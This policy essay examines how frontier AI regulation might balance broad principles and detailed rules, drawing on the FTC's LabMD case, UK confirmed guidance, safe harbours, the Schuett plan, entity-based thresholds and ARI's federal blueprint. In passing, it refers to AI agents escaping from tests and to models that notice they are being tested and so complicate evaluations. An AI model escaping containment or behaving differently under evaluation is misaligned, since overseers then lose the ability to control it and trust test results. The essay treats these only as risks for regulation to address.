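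Precedent develops slowly, and a long case can end without clarifying anything. LabMD was an American laboratory that tested for cancer. In 2005 someone installed LimeWire, a music-sharing program, on its billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people. A security company called Tiversa downloaded the file in 2008 and offered LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and in 2009 Tiversa arranged for the file to reach the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency.

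The FTC enforces a ban on "unfair" business practices, a standard that Congress deliberately left undefined. In 2013 it accused LabMD of failing to provide reasonable data security. According to CDT's *LabMD FTC Tackling Unfair Data Security Practices Eleventh Circuit* (2017), an administrative judge dismissed the complaint in November 2015, and the FTC's commissioners overruled that decision the following year. They ordered the laboratory, which had closed by then, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information and to have an outside expert assess it every two years for 20 years.

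A federal appeals court threw the order out in June 2018. In *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018), Judge Tjoflat wrote that the order demanded a complete overhaul of LabMD's programme but "says precious little about how this is to be accomplished". He illustrated the problem by imagining an attempt to enforce the order. The FTC tells a court that LabMD's programme lacks some safeguard, "x". LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable programme doesn't need x, and an equally qualified FTC expert disagrees. Nothing in the order shows which of them is right, so the FTC can't prove a breach. If the court orders LabMD to add x anyway, the FTC may then ask for y and z, until the court is in effect running the company.

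Courts can still use a standard to judge whether a company was careless, but an order about what the company does next has to be much more like a rule. A negligence court also hears experts disagree, but it only has to decide which account is more likely to be right. The FTC's order against LabMD governed the company's future conduct and was backed by penalties, and the FTC would have needed "clear and convincing" evidence that LabMD had disobeyed it. Tjoflat suggested that a narrow order to stop employees installing unauthorised programs would have been easy to enforce.

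The case did little to clarify the law on data security. Tjoflat wrote that once a court or the FTC finds a practice unfair, the finding in effect becomes an addition to the statute. But the judges assumed, without deciding, that LabMD's poor security was unfair. Nine years after the FTC received the file, other companies knew no more about which precautions were reasonable. Manne, Hurwitz and Stout (2018), in *For LabMD, the Devil Is in the Not-So-Well Specified Details*, report that specialists disagreed even about the ruling's importance. Some welcomed it as a rebuke to an overreaching agency, while others called it "quite narrow".

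The FTC responded by writing more detailed orders. Andrew Smith, who ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, describes seven from 2019 in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020). The orders still required companies to run a broad security programme, but also required specific safeguards against the problems in the complaint, such as encryption, access controls or yearly staff training. Outside assessors had to identify the evidence for their conclusions, and the FTC could reject an assessor who did poor work. Senior officers had to certify compliance every year.

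These orders combine a standard with rules drawn from a past failure. *New and improved*, an article published by the University of North Carolina's law journals, questions whether the orders would survive another challenge. The companies had agreed to the orders in settlements, so they had little reason to test them in court.

California's suit against OpenAI could raise the same problem, because the state wants a court to change how the company tests its models. An order to "test models safely" would leave the judge to choose between experts each time the state complained. An order to disconnect experimental agents from the internet, keep their logs and report any escape within a day would be much easier to enforce. The LabMD ruling doesn't bind California's courts, but courts generally want an order to be clear before they punish anyone for disobeying it. However, a detailed order can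 go out of date. If it lasted 20 years, as LabMD's would have, OpenAI would still have to follow safeguards written in 2026 in 2046.

### Guidance that protects the firms that follow it

Before the financial crisis, Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) offered to "confirm" guidance that trade associations had written to explain the FSA's principles. If a firm followed confirmed guidance, the FSA would not take action against it over the conduct the guidance covered. A firm that ignored the guidance did not break a principle just by doing so, and could show that it had met the duty in another way.

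Confirmed guidance gave small firms some certainty without forcing everyone to use the same method. It also let the FSA draw on the industry's knowledge while keeping the power to refuse a weak draft. But the trade association wrote that draft, which gave it influence over the standard. The protection was also incomplete, because the FSA could promise only not to take enforcement action itself, and a customer could still complain to the ombudsman.

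In practice the shield can become a rule. A cautious firm will choose the confirmed method even when another would protect its customers better, because only the confirmed method is certain to satisfy the regulator. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI puts similar pressure on developers, since a company that doesn't sign has to find its own way to show that it complies with the AI Act.

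A safe harbour offers stronger protection, because it can shield a firm from private lawsuits as well as from the regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* proposed one in 2025. Government-licensed private bodies would certify developers that volunteered, and certified developers would be protected from liability when customers misused their models. An early version of California's SB 813 would also have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury and property damage.

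Private certifiers could revise their requirements faster than a legislature can pass a statute. But they could also compete to write the easiest requirements, since developers would choose among them. In the earlier example of a $100 million accident, spending $3 million on care was best for society and cut the chance of the accident from 10% to 5%. Suppose a certifier requires only $1 million of care, which cuts the chance to 8%. A developer with full protection from lawsuits will spend the $1 million and stop. The total expected cost to society is then $9 million, compared with $8 million at the right level of care, and the victims bear most of it.

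California avoided this danger by weakening the reward. Under the current version of SB 813, an audit is not conclusive, so an audited developer can still lose in court if it was careless. This gives developers a reason to do more than the auditor asks, but less reason to pay for an audit. A legislature could choose something in between, such as the rebuttable presumption of reasonable care in Colorado's abandoned act.

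### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues propose a plan for frontier AI that combines several of these methods. It starts with principles under close oversight and adds rules as knowledge grows. The first duties might require developers to reduce risks "to an acceptable level". Governments would urgently need to hire people who could judge whether developers had done so.

The oversight would have to be intrusive. Before releasing a new system, a developer might have to submit a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough. Regulators would need the power to demand information and correct bad practices, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. Outside testers would look for dangerous capabilities in models and check whether companies had followed their own policies.

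Schuett and colleagues choose the level of detail separately for each duty. Four questions set the upper limit:

- How well do people understand the risk?
- Is it clear which behaviour would reduce it?
- How much does legal certainty matter?
- Do the companies' interests match the public's?

Another four questions determine whether the legislature, a regulator or a body that writes voluntary technical standards should supply the detail:

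- Who has the necessary expertise and information?
- How often will the requirement need an update, and how hard is it to change?
- Whose interests match the purpose of the law?
- Can the body that delegates the work supervise the body that does it?

Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices from a 2023 British policy paper. The table shows three of them.

| Practice | Detail recommended at first | Who should supply it |
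|---|---|---|
| Reporting information about models and incidents | High | Mainly regulators |
| Protecting models from theft | Medium | Regulators and technical standards bodies, with help from national security experts |
| Testing models for dangerous capabilities | Low | Mainly developers, under close oversight |

Reporting rules can be detailed because governments already know which kinds of information they need and companies have commercial reasons to withhold it. A regulator can also collect information without knowing how to make a model safe.

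Security rules are harder to write because much depends on how a company builds its systems, and methods of attacking AI are still developing. But national security agencies know a good deal about spies and sophisticated thieves, including things that private companies may not know. A regulator with help from these agencies could sometimes write better instructions than the developers could.

Testing for dangerous capabilities gets the least detail. A model may seem unable to do something until a skilled tester gives it the right tools, instructions or extra training. The best way to draw out these abilities varies between models, and a developer's staff usually know their model best, which is a good reason not to write one protocol for everyone. But those staff work for a company that would rather find nothing dangerous. Outside testers would need enough access to repeat the work, or the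 regulator would learn only what the developer was willing to discover.

American states have so far adopted half of this plan. Laws such as SB 53 give developers the freedom that comes with principles but not the close oversight that was supposed to accompany it.

The plan also has no clear trigger for the move to rules. Regulators are to act when practices have matured, but a developer that dislikes a proposed rule can always argue that more research is needed. A law could require the regulator to decide every year, for each duty, whether to write a rule, and to publish its reasons if it doesn't.

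Regulation does not always become more detailed with experience. The American nuclear regulator began with specific requirements for power plants. Schuett and colleagues recount that it moved towards principles from the 1990s, after those requirements had burdened operators without preventing accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. As they point out, the comparison with AI is imperfect. Government experts initially knew more than the nuclear industry because the technology came out of the military, whereas AI companies know more than the government.

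### The seven assumptions in late 2026

Schuett and colleagues base their advice on seven assumptions.

| Assumption | How it stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks from frontier AI are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true of rare disasters, less so of agents escaping from tests, which is now a documented danger |
| Many safety practices are new | Mostly true; models that notice they are being tested have made testing harder |
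| Developers are best placed to invent safety practices | Probably true, since they have the models, the money and many of the leading researchers |
| Developers' interests differ from the public's | True; even Anthropic's chief executive warns of a race to the bottom |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | True; public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been far too high |
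| Regulators can assess companies' practices better than they can write detailed rules | Largely untested for AI |
| Developers can handle legal uncertainty | True of the largest companies' finances, but doubtful as a guide to their behaviour |

Some of these assumptions are in tension. Developers may be best at inventing safeguards, but they have little reason to invent one that would delay a profitable release. Schuett and colleagues concede that it's unclear whether this conflict of interest favours rules or principles. A company that would interpret a principle to suit itself might also exploit the gaps in a rule.

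The sixth assumption matters most, because the whole plan relies on officials to catch bad interpretations. It is plausible up to a point. An official who couldn't design a secure test environment might still notice that a developer has no alarm to warn of an escape. Australia's nursing-home inspectors applied broad standards fairly consistently, though they had advantages that officials overseeing AI lack.

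But an official with little expertise may not notice what is missing from a safety case. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20 of every 100 safety cases are inadequate and that officials wrongly reject 10% of the good ones. If they catch 70% of the bad ones, they approve 72 good cases and 6 bad ones, so about 8% of the approved cases are inadequate. If they catch only 30%, they approve 14 bad cases, and the share rises to about 16%. That is barely better than the 20% without any review, and the developers could now point to an official approval.

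The FSA had years of contact with the banking industry and still did not properly question how Northern Rock would survive without its lenders. There is hardly any record of how well officials judge frontier AI, since the EU's power to fine model providers is only months old and American states have mostly not asked officials to judge whether safety practices are adequate. Until officials have shown that they can judge well, it would be unwise to rely on them where lawmakers already know enough to write a rule.

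Schuett and colleagues defend the seventh assumption by pointing to the developers' size. A handful of companies with millions of customers and valuations in the billions can afford lawyers and survive an unexpected fine. By late 2026, this is even more plausible for the leading companies. But a company that can survive uncertainty may still respond badly to it, by taking too much or too little care or by refusing to supply customers such as hospitals.

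The assumption fails if the law covers small companies. If Europe's compute threshold eventually covers more than a hundred models, as forecasters expected, some of their developers may not have the money to cope with years of doubt about what "acceptable" means. A government that wants to start with principles therefore has to be careful about which companies they apply to.

### Regulating companies instead of models

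*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes applying frontier AI law to companies based on how much they spend. Its sample text covers any developer that spends, or plans to spend, more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. This threshold would exclude start-ups and let officials concentrate on a few large companies.

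They argue that a trigger based on the computation used to train a model will soon become unreliable. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it had more time to work through a question. It also released a much smaller version that still beat many leading models at coding, though training it almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's 2026 models have since made this argument much stronger.

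Computation is also becoming harder to count. A legislature would have to decide whether to include computation used to produce artificial training data, in failed training runs, and for any learning after a model's release. States could decide differently, and companies could design their training to stay just below the limit. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities would avoid the counting, but it would give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

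Many dangers also come from how a company operates. An employee might sabotage the company's security systems, or a foreign government might steal a secret training method that isn't part of any one model. Two models could be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a batch of pills that has left the factory doesn't usually become more dangerous because of what its maker does next.

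They expect a spending trigger to need fewer updates because the list of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. This is probably right for a law aimed only at the frontier, but it is less convincing for one meant to cover every developer of a dangerous model. If training became three times as efficient each year, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $37 million in three years, and its developer could be far too small to reach the threshold. Companies could also argue about which expenses count as research, or split the work among several firms.

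Ball and Ramakrishnan deliberately leave open what the covered companies should have to do. Their proposal is therefore an alternative to compute thresholds more than to Schuett and colleagues' plan. It could even fix a weakness in that plan, since companies that spend $1 billion a year on research are the most able to cope with vague duties.

### Federal standards that officials rewrite on a schedule

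ARI's blueprint of August 2026 would introduce binding federal requirements much sooner. It covers developers that have trained a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, or have started to, and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework for five areas of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats
- cyberattacks
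- the automation of AI research
- harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence campaigns
- autonomy, including loss of control

The framework would explain how the company tests for each risk, which results would require it to act, and when it would tell the government. After companies submit their first frameworks, a regulator would set minimum standards for all of them and revise those standards on a fixed cycle. It would draw on developers' commitments, independent research and its own examiners' findings. No revision could lower the margin of safety, but the regulator could drop a technical requirement if a better method gave the public at least as much protection.

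ARI says that if one developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator can require more of every developer in the next cycle. But a developer that found a safeguard useful but costly might keep quiet about it, so the regulator couldn't rely on developers to volunteer what they had learned.

ARI separates two kinds of examination. *Compliance assurance* checks whether a developer follows its framework, while *adequacy assurance* checks whether the framework meets the federal minimum. Checking compliance resembles applying a rule, and private verifiers could eventually do much of it. Checking adequacy needs more judgement and affects what the next standards should contain, so ARI would never delegate it. Government teams would test the models and inspect the companies, in a system that copies the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest American banks.

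Private verifiers would take on work in stages. At first only government examiners would check developers, because ARI finds that no healthy market for independent verification exists yet. Later, each developer would face both a government examiner and a private verifier of its choice. In the final stage, two private verifiers would examine each area, one chosen by the developer and one by the government. The second opinion would make it harder for a developer to profit from hiring a lenient verifier. The government would still do some of the examinations itself.

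Developers have less reason to welcome ARI's plan than SB 813, because the plan offers them no help in court and lets states demand more than the federal minimum. But participation is compulsory, so the plan doesn't have to reward developers for joining. It does depend on Congress passing it and on enough expert examiners being willing to work for the government.

The plan also begins with the 10²⁶ threshold, which leading models already fall below. ARI expects this problem and would have the regulator adjust the threshold, then replace it with a workable test of capability. Until then, Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending trigger would be simpler, because it would cover everything a large developer does, including its smaller models.

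### When the rules fall behind

A regulator that rewrites its standards on a schedule will always work from somewhat old evidence. If it needs *p* months to prepare each revision and issues a new one every *c* months, the average age of the evidence behind the current version is

*p* + *c* ÷ 2

The table uses invented schedules and shows how many generations of models would separate the evidence from the models in use.

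| Preparation | Time between revisions | Average age of evidence | Generations behind, with a new one every six months | Generations behind, with a new one every two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 24 months | 24 months | 4 | 12 |
| 6 months | 12 months | 12 months | 2 | 6 |
| 2 months | 3 months | 3.5 months | about 0.6 | about 1.8 |

Quarterly revisions would keep up best, but they would leave little time for consultation, and developers would barely have adapted to one version before the next arrived. ARI doesn't fix the length of its revision cycle. Because automated AI research could outrun both the standards and the examinations, ARI would require developers to report every quarter on how much of their research AI does, and to report any major change within four business days. These reports would show the regulator that its rules were going out of date, but wouldn't supply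 new ones.

Some rules go out of date more slowly. A duty to keep logs, report escapes or name a responsible executive can remain useful for several generations of models, while a list of required tests may be obsolete within one. Rule-makers can therefore probably keep up with how companies handle information, security and responsibility, but not with the details of testing and training if progress continues to accelerate.

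For those details, governments could slow development down or rely on quicker judgements. Amodei suggests waiting 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. That would be too short for a regulator to rewrite its rules under any schedule in the table, except perhaps the quarterly one. It might be long enough for examiners to judge a single model against a broad duty, so the pause would help standards more than rules.

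ARI would add an emergency power for dangers the current standards don't cover. Senior officials could stop a developer from training, using or releasing a model, or recall one already in use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. These limits would restrain officials who acted for political reasons. But the evidence might not be available in time, especially if the model was new and its developer held the records.

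An outdated rule can do harm even when everyone obeys it, because a developer that has passed the required tests may stop looking for newer dangers. Lawmakers can reduce that risk by keeping the broad duty in force alongside the rules, as the High Court did for payment protection insurance. Developers would lose some of the certainty that rules are meant to provide, but they would have a reason to act on a danger before the regulator made a rule about it.

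Someone also has to bear the burden of delay while the experts disagree. Under most current laws, a developer may go ahead unless an official or a court stops it. ARI would reverse this in some cases. If examiners and a developer disputed whether a safeguard was adequate, the developer would halt further work or release until they had settled the question. This would give the developer a strong reason to produce its evidence quickly. But an overcautious examiner could hold up a useful model for months, so the developer would need a fast appeal to someone who understood the evidence.
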